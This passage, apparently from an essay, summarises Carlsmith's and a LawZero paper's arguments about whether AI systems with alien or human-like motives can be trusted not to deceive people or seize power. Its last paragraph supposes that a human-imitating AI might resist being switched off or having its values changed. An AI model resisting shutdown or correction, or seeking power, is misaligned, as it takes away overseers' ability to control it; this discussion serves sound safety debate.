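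On this view, a system's reasons for refusing to deceive people or seize power matter most, and they need to work only in situations where the system has the chance to do so. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. A system that refused every opportunity to seize power could be safe even if its taste in music and its reasons for refusing were nothing like ours.

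This weakens the second premise to something a developer might achieve, but unfamiliar situations remain a problem. Carlsmith admits that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that a system with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. He calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives "extremely dangerous", though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

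Human-like motives bring risks of their own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that human-like drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. An AI that imitated Ruth faithfully might therefore resist when its developers tried to switch it off or change its values.
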